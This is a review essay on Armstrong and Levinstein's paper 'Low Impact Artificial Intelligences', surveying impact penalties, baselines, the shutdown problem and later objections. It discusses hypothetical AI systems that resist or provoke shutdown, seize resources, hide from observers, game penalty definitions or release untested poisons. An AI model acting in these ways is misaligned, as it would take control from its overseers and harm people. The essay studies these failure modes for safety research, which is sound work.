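# Armstrong and Levinstein's "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" and the objections to impact measures

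## The problem up to 2015: resource acquisition and safe shutdown

An impact measure is a rule that puts a number on how much an AI system's behaviour changes the world. A designer with a good measure could give a powerful system a simple task and subtract points for the changes it makes along the way. Armstrong and Levinstein, both then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out several early candidates in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They wanted AI to be "low impact", meaning that it should leave the world, in the respects that matter, much as it would have been if nobody had switched it on.

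The proposal addresses a worry about AI systems' goals. Much of AI theory describes a system's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers being better. For each available action, the system averages the numbers of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average. If the number is a count of paperclips, an even chance of 100 paperclips or none averages 50 and beats a certain 40. The system places no value on anything the function leaves out.

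Armstrong and Levinstein give three examples of goals: "make paperclips", "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak system would probably pursue these as its owners intended, by improving a factory, sorting messages, or looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful system could also take over the Earth's resources to make paperclips, then move on to other planets. It could stop spam by shutting down the internet, or eliminate the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The paperclip case is somewhat worse because a naive version of that goal requires the disaster, since more resources mean more paperclips, while the spam and cancer goals merely permit one.

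### Why so many goals reward taking resources

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems of almost any kind would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. Energy, matter and computing hardware help with nearly every task, so a system that is good at finding means to its ends would seek them even if it had no desire for power. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a superintelligent system would by default have an incentive to take resources that humanity is currently using.

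Capping the goal doesn't obviously help. Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out that a system asked for only 1,000 paperclips may spend every resource it has on making sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. Letting the system settle for any plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of success isn't enough either, because the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would meet that threshold.

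Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the resource argument into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into $n$ regions, each in some state $s_i$, and give the agent a utility function that adds up over regions:

$$U(s_1, \ldots, s_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is constant, meaning that nothing that happens there directly affects its score. It may still have a reason to act there. Suppose the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that eventually replaces whatever resources it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. Adding those actions to the plan never lowers the agent's score, and the agent can use any surplus in the regions that do count. If people live in the region the agent is indifferent to, it has no reason to spare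 that region and quite possibly a reason to take its resources.

Other writers had replied that intelligent systems would find it profitable to cooperate and trade. In this model they do, but only while trade brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are not difficult and that the real physical world isn't divided into independent regions. The result applies only to agents that pick the best available plan for a fixed utility function, and it doesn't show how closely any actual AI resembles such an agent.

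### Forbidding harms, or limiting change

The standard remedy is to add conditions to the goal, such as telling the system to cure cancer without killing anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein show that the list grows with the system's power. A more powerful system must also be told not to cause deaths inadvertently, imprison people, or reduce their happiness or sense of liberty. Someone has to foresee each route to harm and define words like "liberty" precisely enough for a machine. The "Friendly AI" school of research aimed to specify all this in as much detail as possible, while others hoped a system could learn it from feedback.

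Limiting how much a system changes the world in general avoids the need to list every outcome it must not cause. The system would make a few more paperclips or kill a few cancer cells, and otherwise disturb nothing. Covering the Earth in factories is a large change by any reasonable definition, and so are most of the catastrophes that nobody thought to forbid.

Limiting the size of the changes a system makes might be simpler than listing the harmful ones, because judging whether a change is big might not depend on everything people care about, as judging whether it is bad does. The disasters in question are so large that even a crude measure of size could catch them. A limit on size is also more likely to keep working as the system becomes more capable, since a list that was complete for a weak system would not cover the new things a stronger one can do.

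People working on the problem knew this was only a hope. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its own memory chips are physical. Taylor and colleagues raised a different difficulty with the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. The AI shouldn't strip the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should let the family's fortunes improve, which may also be a large effect. If distinguishing these effects requires a full account of human values, "big" is no easier to define than "bad", and the approach loses its main attraction.

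### The missing definition of shutdown

Armstrong had meanwhile been working on off-switches. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could still misbehave, but it would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, all of MIRI, and Armstrong took up the same difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they study a simple case, the shutdown problem, in which the creators try to turn the agent off with a button. An agent can't pursue its goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep people from pressing the button.

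Their model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers start with two utility functions, $U_N$ for normal operation and $U_S$ for shutting down, and have to combine them. If shutdown pays too little, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press. If it pays too much, the agent has an incentive to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming. A technique of Armstrong's balances the two with a correction term that depends on the first action, $a_1$:

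$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The agent now expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds of a press. But it also won't give up any utility to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button, because $f$ makes up for whatever it loses under $U_S$. It can also gain by pressing the button itself. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, for an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it raises its expected value to 10. Soares and colleagues conclude that the problem is open.

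All of that concerns how to combine the two functions, and it assumes that somebody has already written $U_S$. According to the paper's fourth footnote, this assumption is unrealistic because safe shutdown is itself hard to define. The fifth section explains why. An AI on a single computer that has barely interacted with the outside world could save its state to disk and cut the power. But an AI halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it gives up control of its heavy machinery at once. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the order to stop.

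Later work has tended to avoid this problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), for instance, formally defines not resisting shutdown. It can account for harm by counting as safe only those states in which the agent shuts down harmlessly, but it does not define harmless shutdown. The importance of the whole problem is also disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading presentations of it strengthen the case for existential risk, and finds that some of the proposed solutions have serious drawbacks.

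### "Stop, changing as little as possible"

Low impact suggests a way to fill the gap, which is that $U_S$ could reward the AI for stopping while changing as little as possible. Neither Armstrong and Levinstein nor Soares and colleagues propose this, and the argument that follows is an inference from reading their two papers together.

The instruction rules out extreme ways of making sure the AI stays off, such as first building an army of guards to stop anyone from ever turning it back on. It also needs no separate clause for cranes, chemicals or half-laid gas pipes. But "as little as possible" means nothing until someone specifies what to compare the result with.

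Suppose a crane on the building site is holding a steel beam above the street when the order to stop arrives. One possible comparison is with the world in which the AI was never switched on, which Armstrong and Levinstein use. That world contains no building, so the AI does best by taking the structure down, carting away the steel and filling in the foundations. It therefore goes on operating heavy machinery for days after being told to stop. If the programmers pressed the button because the AI was malfunctioning, this is one of the outcomes they least want.

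If the baseline is instead a world in which the AI halts when the signal comes, halting has zero impact by definition. Whether the beam then stays where it is or falls, the measure counts no impact, because the same thing happens in the baseline. The measure therefore assigns no penalty to leaving machinery unattended, but it would penalize the AI for lowering the beam gently to the ground.

A site manager would want the beam lowered, the crane locked, the site fenced off and the walls left standing, instead of either of these. One could make that the baseline, but then somebody has to describe a properly closed site, a properly closed chemical plant, and so on, which is the original problem of defining safe shutdown. Low impact seems to help with part of the problem, by discouraging extravagant precautions, while moving the hard part into the choice of baseline.

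It would also leave the other half of the shutdown problem unsolved, because even a perfect $U_S$ doesn't remove the agent's incentives to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues are also sceptical of penalties in general. They argue that an agent penalised for deception has an incentive to find ways of misleading people that don't meet the definition of "deception". They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. A penalty on change seems open to much the same objection.

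The second paper doesn't cite the first, although Armstrong co-wrote both and both cite his 2015 workshop paper on how an AI could acquire values.

### Who made the connections, and when

The link between low impact and resource acquisition goes back at least to Armstrong's 2012 blog post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which uses an earlier name for the same idea. The post's aim is an AI that accomplishes some small goal "without transforming the universe into computronium" (matter arranged for computing). The later paper, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describes a paperclip maker that seizes the planet's resources, but cites Omohundro only on the instability of goals that are not utility functions. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, an undated document from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, makes the connection more explicit. It describes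 resource acquisition as a natural subgoal for many tasks and suggests research on "domestic" goals, which call for plans of limited consequence.

It is harder to say who connected low impact with safe shutdown. The 2012 post recommends reduced impact partly because it would give people time to correct errors, a related idea, but doesn't discuss how an AI should stop. Soares and Fallenstein list low impact and corrigibility as separate open problems within one chapter. The survey groups them under the heading "Corrigibility and Domesticity", but discusses shutdown under corrigibility and resources under domesticity. Taylor and colleagues come closer, writing that low-impact measures, among other things, would make it easier to design systems that fail gracefully and allow modification.

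*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off. Such an AI should not blow up the world to get itself switched off, or launch other powerful AIs to check that the shutdown succeeded. Conitzer therefore wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", and describes research on minimising changes to the environment, including Armstrong and Levinstein's, as closely related to that requirement.

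The paper has 2015 on its first page but was released in May 2017. Armstrong posted the first ideas for it in 2012. In a February 2013 follow-up, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, he noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for the same thing is "domesticity". In another that November, *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*, he worked through a scenario with a comet and a giant laser on the moon. *Corrigibility* appeared at a workshop in January 2015. In April of that year Armstrong published a post called "High impact from low impact", a title that the paper reuses for one of its sections. A draft with Levinstein existed by 2016, when Taylor and colleagues cited it as an unpublished 2015 work titled "Reduced Impact Artificial Intelligences". Armstrong announced the write-up on 23 May 2017 in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, and the paper went onto the preprint server arXiv that month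 under its present title.

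## How the paper defines low impact, 2015 to 2017

### A goal with an upper limit

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's utility function as a subtraction:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

The active goal $u$ is the AI's task, such as filtering spam. The impact penalty $R$ measures how much the AI changes the world, and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1, $\mu$ is 10, and a paperclip maker can choose from three plans.

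| Plan | $u$ | $R$ | $U = u - 10R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make most of the paperclips with the existing machines | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Take over other factories to make all of them | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |

The AI picks the second plan. It would never pick one with $R$ above 0.1, because the penalty would then exceed 1, the maximum value of $u$, and doing nothing would score better. A commenter made this point in 2012 under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where Armstrong's example was an AI whose utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand. If $u$ had no upper limit, the AI could make up for a large penalty by making more paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score close to the limit should be fairly easy to reach, presumably so that the AI doesn't need a drastic plan.

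Most of the formulas Armstrong and Levinstein suggest for $R$ can't exceed 1, although they write that $R$, unlike $u$, has no upper limit. Under those formulas, if $\mu$ is 10 and each paperclip earns one point, eleven paperclips would outweigh the penalty for any catastrophe, so the limit on $u$ matters even more than they suggest.

The penalty also gives the AI a reason to stop checking its work. Going from 99% to 99.9% certainty that it has finished the task adds only 0.009 to the expected value of $u$, so the AI would accept at most 0.0009 more impact for that gain. Choosing $\mu$ is a separate problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight in a later kind of penalty with one that adjusts while the system runs.

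### A world in which the AI never starts

The baseline for $R$ is a world in which the AI never starts. Armstrong and Levinstein give this world a definite probability by imagining that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas. The signal almost always gets through and the AI starts, which they call event $X$. Very occasionally the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off, which is event $\neg X$. The AI has low impact if the future it expects given $X$ is close to the future it expects given $\neg X$.

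The noise ensures that $\neg X$ is possible. The probability of an event $A$ given $\neg X$ is $P(A \text{ and } \neg X)$ divided by $P(\neg X)$, which is undefined if $P(\neg X)$ is zero. Since $P(\neg X)$ can be very small, the designers can still expect to use the machine they built.

A separate question is how rare $\neg X$ can safely be. Armstrong described the general technique in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied with two problems. First, a system that reasons from an extremely improbable event can reach strange beliefs, such as that its whole picture of the world is mistaken. Second, its behaviour depends on what people would do in a situation they had thought practically impossible, and they may well panic if a device that works 99.9999% of the time fails.

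In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a March 2015 post that the paper cites in a footnote, Armstrong worried that people who found the AI off would either conclude that all their models were wrong or turn it on again. His solution is to send the signal through two stages. The first blocks it 1% of the time and the second blocks it, say, once in a million times, and people can't tell which stage was responsible. Anyone who finds the AI off will be about 99.99% sure that the first stage blocked the signal. A 1% failure is likely enough to plan for, so people can commit beforehand to leaving the AI off. The AI still uses the one-in-a-million event as its baseline, so Christiano's worry about strange beliefs remains.

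In another footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein mention that a causal comparison might be preferable, but they keep ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. Conditioning on $\neg X$ in the ordinary way can also change the probabilities of other events, including the causes of $\neg X$. If a fire in the building were the usual reason for a blocked signal, the baseline would be a world with a fire in it.

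Even an AI that starts and then does nothing changes the world if people know about it. They may write about it, invest in it or build another. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box to hide whether it is on. Boxes are usually proposed to confine an AI, but here the penalty is supposed to do that. Any visible effects should then come from the AI's decisions rather than its existence. The table above lists zero impact for doing nothing, which assumes that the box works perfectly.

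### Never switched on, or switched on and idle

Some accounts of the proposal use a different baseline, in which the AI is running but takes no action. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues worked from the unpublished draft and summarised its general theme as a comparison with a "null policy", whereas the published paper uses $\neg X$. Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital article, *Low impact*, also measures impact from a policy of doing nothing.

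Under Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, people's reactions to the AI's existence count as impact. If the baseline were a null policy instead, people would know about the AI in both worlds, so those reactions would mostly cancel out and the box would no longer serve its purpose.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) distinguish Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which the agent is never deployed, from their own, in which the agent follows a policy of taking no action. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) still use the never-deployed baseline. They treat the value that people would get with no agent deployed as the line between helpful and harmful performance. They add a second reference point for catastrophes, because even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below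 that line.

### Billions of variables

Krakovna and colleagues point out that an impact penalty needs both a baseline and a way to measure how far the world has moved from it. Measuring this is difficult because everything an AI does or doesn't do rearranges particles, and the differences spread. An exact description of the world would change if the US president's atoms ended up slightly to the left of where they would have been, even though nobody cares about that difference.

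Comparing exact worlds therefore fails, because a world that contains the running AI has probability zero given $\neg X$, and a world that doesn't has probability zero given $X$. Armstrong and Levinstein's first remedy is coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's 2012 list included the price of travelling circus tickets and the amount of pesticide used on strawberries.

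The idea is to choose so many unrelated variables that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong called this "twenty (million) questions" in 2012, and by the time of the paper the number had grown to twenty billion. The list must leave out variables too closely tied to the AI. The AI's electricity consumption would reveal that it is running, but the whole county's consumption is acceptable if normal variation hides the AI's share.

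Nobody has to measure all these variables, because they only serve to sort possible worlds into groups. The AI uses its own model of the world to estimate the probability of each group given $X$ and given $\neg X$, so it's important that the AI can't tamper with that model. The definitions can also be rough. The "Shanghai stock exchange" could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In worlds without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the definition would still sort those worlds the same way whether or not the AI was on.

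Somebody still has to choose the variables, and it isn't clear that they can do so without referring to human values. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system could generate the list from its own model of the world. But in *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a problem that can arise if the list simply tracks large physical objects. An AI might work out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial compared with that shift.

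### Testing the formula

If $V_w$ is the list of values that the variables take in world $w$, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest this penalty:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The AI compares the probability of each possible list of values with the AI on and with the AI off. The penalty is the largest difference it finds for any list.

A small example shows a serious weakness. The calculation is not Armstrong and Levinstein's. The example has 30 yes/no variables, of which one is vital, such as whether humanity survives, and the other 29 are independent fair coin tosses. Humanity is certain to survive if the AI stays off and certain not to if it starts. The coins are fair in both cases.

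With the AI off, each list that has "yes" for survival and a given sequence of 29 tosses has probability $2^{-29}$, or about two in a billion. With the AI on, those lists have probability zero and the corresponding lists with "no" have probability $2^{-29}$, so the largest difference in any list's probability is $2^{-29}$. If $\mu$ is 10, a plan that fully achieves the goal and ends humanity scores about 0.99999998.

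Yet the two futures have nothing in common, so total variation distance, a standard measure, gives 1. It adds up all the differences in probability and halves the sum, which gives 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Taylor and colleagues mention another measure, earth mover's distance, which treats probability as a pile of earth and measures how much has to move and how far. The table counts each changed variable as one unit of distance, and adds two cases in which the AI does no harm but makes some of the coins always land heads.

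| Effect of the AI | Armstrong and Levinstein's formula | Total variation | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | 2 in a billion | 1 | 1 |
| One coin always lands heads | 2 in a billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten coins always land heads | 2 in a million | 0.999 | 5 |

The formula gives human extinction the same penalty as fixing one coin, and about a thousandth of the penalty for fixing ten. Raising $\mu$ doesn't help, because it increases all three penalties by the same factor. Total variation penalizes extinction only slightly more than fixing ten coins, and earth mover's distance penalizes it much less. None of these measures reflects that one variable matters more than the others.

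Adding variables makes the formula worse, because each extra coin halves the penalty for extinction. Armstrong and Levinstein expected the opposite. They picture the variables as defining a many-dimensional box that the AI must stay inside, so that each new variable constrains it further. That would be true of a rule that limits each variable separately, which would detect the extinction in the example, but their formula compares complete lists of values. They offer the formula only as one option and mention that "softer" versions could also work, so the example is an objection to this formula, not to coarse-graining in general.

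Naiff and Goel restate the idea with a similar-looking formula that compares the values of the variables rather than their probabilities, taking the expected size of the largest change in any variable. Extinction gets the full penalty of 1. But if the coins fall independently in the two worlds, an idle AI gets almost the same penalty, because at least one of 29 coins nearly always lands differently.

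### How much it matters whether the AI is on

Armstrong and Levinstein's next measure starts from the thought that if a powerful AI is about to remake the world, few facts about the future matter more than whether somebody switched it on. If the AI has low impact, that fact should matter no more than many others. They express this with a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of facts that are compatible with both $X$ and $\neg X$:

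$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\ \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup \neg X) \right|$$

The penalty is the largest change that learning that the AI is on can make to the expected value of any utility function $u'$, given any group of known facts $\mathcal{S}$. The definition includes known facts because an AI can change which information matters. In Armstrong's 2012 example, the name of the next US president normally matters more than the fact that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind, but the fact about hacking matters more if an AI is planning to take over the world this year.

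This measure handles the extinction example well, as long as at least one function in $\mathcal{U}$ values human survival. The designers can include many functions as a precaution without knowing which is right, as long as the right one is among them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a set likely to cover everything humans might care about. They would exclude functions that care directly about whether the AI is on.

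The formula still needs work. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes its contribution to the penalty 1,000 times as large, so the functions need a common scale, which the paper doesn't supply. The formula also takes the maximum over every group of facts, however unlikely. If $\mathcal{F}$ includes the possibility that somebody has wired a bomb to the AI's power supply, then turning the AI on makes an enormous difference given that fact, and a harmless AI gets a huge penalty. Weighting the groups by their probability would presumably help.

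### Leaving no trace

If somebody lived in London in the nineteenth century and nobody today could tell from all the available evidence whether they existed, their impact was probably very low. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to an AI. They ask whether an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could tell from a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years after the signal, whether the AI had been on. The AI can't run such a reasoner, so it has to estimate what the reasoner would conclude.

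With access to everything in the slice, an ideal reasoner might always detect the AI, however careful the AI had been. The final version of the measure therefore asks how much of the evidence the reasoner would need. Let $g^\rho$ be a random sample containing a proportion $\rho$ of the data in the slice, $b$ the background information from before the signal, and $\mathbb{E}'$ the AI's own estimate of an expected value. Then equation (3) of the paper is:

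$$R = \min_{\rho} \left\{ \mathbb{E}'\left( \frac{P(g^{\rho} \mid X, b)}{P(g^{\rho} \mid \neg X, b)} \right) > 10, \ \text{or} \ \mathbb{E}'\left( \frac{P(g^{\rho} \mid \neg X, b)}{P(g^{\rho} \mid X, b)} \right) > 10 \right\}$$

$R$ is the smallest proportion of the data at which one hypothesis is expected to make the sample more than ten times as probable as the other does. Armstrong and Levinstein call the choice of ten somewhat arbitrary.

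Used as a penalty, this measure punishes a discreet AI more than a conspicuous one. An AI that covers the Earth in factories leaves traces everywhere, so a thousandth of the data might reveal it, giving $R = 0.001$. A discreet AI might go unnoticed until the reasoner had 60% of the data, giving $R = 0.6$. Under $U = u - \mu R$ with $\mu = 10$, the first AI scores 0.99 if it fully achieves its goal ($u = 1$), while the second scores −5.1 even if $u = 0.9$. The intention is clear enough from the text, but the measure has to be inverted, for instance by replacing $R$ with $1 - R$.

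The ratios cause a further difficulty because their denominators can be very close to zero. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky was alarmed when somebody wrote an impact penalty with such a denominator on a whiteboard, since an agent with that penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. In equation (3) the penalty itself can't become vast, because $\rho$ never exceeds 1, but the average inside it can. A one-in-a-million chance of a ratio of a billion adds 1,000 to the average, which is far above the threshold of ten. A very small sample could then count as detection even if it almost never revealed anything.

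An AI can also be hard to detect without leaving the world alone. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI with an impact penalty discreetly using every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it. A measure based on detection seems especially likely to encourage this.

### Comparing the shapes of two futures

The last approach compares the probabilities of future worlds with and without the AI, and doesn't require anyone to choose variables or utility functions. Without a powerful AI, the future is uncertain and probability is spread over many different worlds. An AI that pushes hard towards one goal would concentrate the probability on a few. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing general features of the two distributions, such as their averages, spread and peaks.

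Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a distribution with the right features even though it has thoroughly reshaped the actual worlds to suit its goal. In the extinction example, for instance, changing "yes" to "no" for human survival leaves the distribution's spread and peaks exactly as they were.

The standard way to compare two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it doesn't work here. Writing $P_X$ and $P_{\neg X}$ for the distributions with the AI on and off, it is:

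$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\neg X} \,\|\, P_X) = \sum_w P_{\neg X}(w) \log \frac{P_{\neg X}(w)}{P_X(w)}$$

Every world in which the AI stays off has probability zero under $P_X$, so the fraction divides by zero and the result is infinite whatever the AI does. This makes it useless for choosing between plans. In 2012, Armstrong had considered a related measure, the extra information needed to describe one future given the other. He noticed that the shortest description of the future with the AI might be just the AI's source code and the fact that it was on, so a complete transformation of the world could count as a small change.

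Armstrong and Levinstein suggest alternatives called bounded Bregman divergences, which stay finite, but they leave open whether any would work. The simplest adds up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. When the distributions have no worlds in common, as here, the total depends only on how concentrated each distribution is. The total would rise if the AI forced the future into a few outcomes, but an AI that ended humanity and left everything else to chance would score the same as one that did nothing.

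## Chaos and usefulness: two objections and the replies, 2012 to 2017

### Hurricanes and butterflies

Each of these measures compares a world with the AI on to a world with it off, and the two worlds diverge even if the AI does very little. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement eventually changes the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different child is born. The heat from a computer's circuits has similar effects. If every act has the maximum impact, every plan gets the same penalty, and the penalty no longer influences what the AI does. If the AI can instead lower its penalty by undoing these effects, it has a reason to control the weather.

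Yudkowsky made the second objection in 2012, in a comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects. Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked for help with the post, was also pessimistic about the proposal but thought this criticism failed. He argued that because $u$ is limited, the AI would do nothing rather than use nanotechnology whose penalty reliably exceeds the utility it can get from its task.

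This argument works only if an idle AI incurs almost no penalty. If the heat from an idle AI already incurred a penalty of 5, and controlling the weather would cut that to 4, the AI would do better by controlling the weather. Christiano argued that the butterfly effects of an idle machine add almost nothing to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the AI's own predictions. Moving some electrons may decide whether a hurricane forms, but the AI can't predict which way, so it assigns the hurricane practically the same probability whether or not they move.

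Yudkowsky answered with a story in which somebody asks a boxed AI whether a computer program ever halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in a way as close to a hurricane as it can manage.

Christiano replied that the AI would almost never be in a position to realise that a small action would have a large effect. He pictured a hurricane that forms if an odd number of a million small events happen. Changing any one event flips the outcome, but the AI can't predict which way unless it knows nearly all the others. Suppose it is certain about all but 1,000 of the other events, and 99% sure about each of those. Its uncertainty compounds, so changing one more event moves its probability of a hurricane by only $0.98^{1000}$, or about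 two in a billion.

Suppose one hurricane will strike one of 100 regions, and the AI gives each region a 1% chance whether the AI is on or off. The probabilities are the same, so the penalty is zero. But if one compares a single world with the AI on to a single world with it off, the hurricane hits different regions 99% of the time. An AI that estimated the difference between the worlds directly would calculate a large impact, even though it couldn't predict where the hurricane would go. *The mathematics of reduced impact* therefore specifies that the AI should estimate each probability first and subtract afterwards.

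Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same principle to an AI that serves breakfast on the day of a very close election. The AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as high impact, because many minor effects could have swung the election and the AI couldn't have predicted this one. By the same test, the breakfast would count as high impact if the AI had foreseen the result.

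A better forecaster would therefore get larger penalties for the same acts. In the 2012 discussion, Armstrong suggested filling the list of variables with quantities that small disturbances make unpredictable, such as the volatility of the stock market. If an AI could predict its effects even on these, he expected it to do nothing at all.

Another commenter, Wedrifid, then offered a version of Yudkowsky's story that doesn't depend on chaos. In it, the answer "yes" amounts to the proof of a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new energy technology. The AI can foresee all of this, and refusing to answer would reveal how important the question is. Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid, because a single predictable effect of this kind is enough to support the objection.

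Christiano's fallback was an AI that counts only what happens outside its box during the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators destroy everything in the box except one register holding the answer, which they read once the hour is up. Yudkowsky asked whether this was anything more than an AI with a one-hour horizon, a short output and a bomb, since none of the safety seemed to come from measuring impact. Christiano agreed that it was just a formal way of saying "stay in the box". He seems to have been right about electrons and sneezes, but his reply doesn't help with consequences the AI can predict, which include nearly everything people would want from it.

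### Poisoning people at random

Yudkowsky later worried that judging impact by predictions might permit an AI to release poison as long as it couldn't tell who would be hurt. Suppose about 8,000 people die each year in a city of a million, and an AI's factory leaks a poison that kills 100 more residents at random. Each resident's risk of death rises by one in 10,000, so a list with a separate variable for each resident would barely register the leak.

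The obvious remedy is to add a variable for total deaths. The table assumes that deaths are independent, so the yearly total typically varies by about 90 in either direction. The third column gives the total variation distance between the distributions of the yearly total with and without the poison.

| Extra deaths | Rise in each resident's risk | Total variation distance | Rise in expected deaths |
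|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.42 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 1 | 1,000 |

Comparing the probabilities of different totals detects the deaths of 1,000 people but barely detects the deaths of ten, because ordinary variation hides them. But ten extra deaths lower the expected number of survivors by ten, however much the total varies from year to year. So comparing expected utilities can meet the objection if one of the utility functions counts survivors. Someone still has to think of including deaths, as well as injuries, infertility and everything else a poison might do.

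A narrower form of the worry remains even then. Suppose a new chemical is equally likely to save 1,000 lives or to end 1,000. The expected change is zero, so the AI faces no penalty for releasing it. If the AI first learned which effect the chemical would have, it would face a large penalty for releasing it either way. It therefore has a reason to release the chemical without testing it.

### Turning down the penalty

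The most obvious way to get some work out of a low-impact AI is to start with a $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower $\mu$ gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might make the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful.

The paperclip maker shows how this could happen. Its modest plan had a $u$ of 0.9 and an impact of 0.02, while taking over other factories had a $u$ of 1 and an impact of 0.5. As $\mu$ falls, the AI adopts the modest plan at 45 and doesn't take over the factories until about 0.2, so it follows the modest plan over a very wide range of $\mu$.

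The margin exists because the modest plan has so little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that its impact would be so low once people can see that an AI has acted, since the news alone might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI development. The table raises the impact of the modest plan and keeps everything else the same.

| Impact of the modest plan | The AI starts to act when $\mu$ falls below | What it does first | It takes over factories when $\mu$ falls below |
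|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45 | Modest plan | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 2.25 | Modest plan | 1 |
| 0.46 | 2 | Takes over factories | 2 |

In the last row, no value of $\mu$ makes the AI choose the modest plan. Taking over the factories yields 2 points of $u$ per unit of impact, and the modest plan yields slightly less, about 1.96. Whenever the modest plan scores higher than doing nothing, the takeover scores higher still, so lowering $\mu$ in smaller steps wouldn't help.

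Armstrong had set these social effects aside in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He tentatively suggested that a commitment to run a million low-impact experiments might dilute the effect of any one of them. Once such AIs were in general use, another run would make little difference, so the problem would mainly arise with the first few.

### The house its owner can't enter

Dilution doesn't help when the task itself has large consequences. Taylor and colleagues point out that an AI building a house for its operator might score better by keeping the operator out, because living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy for years.

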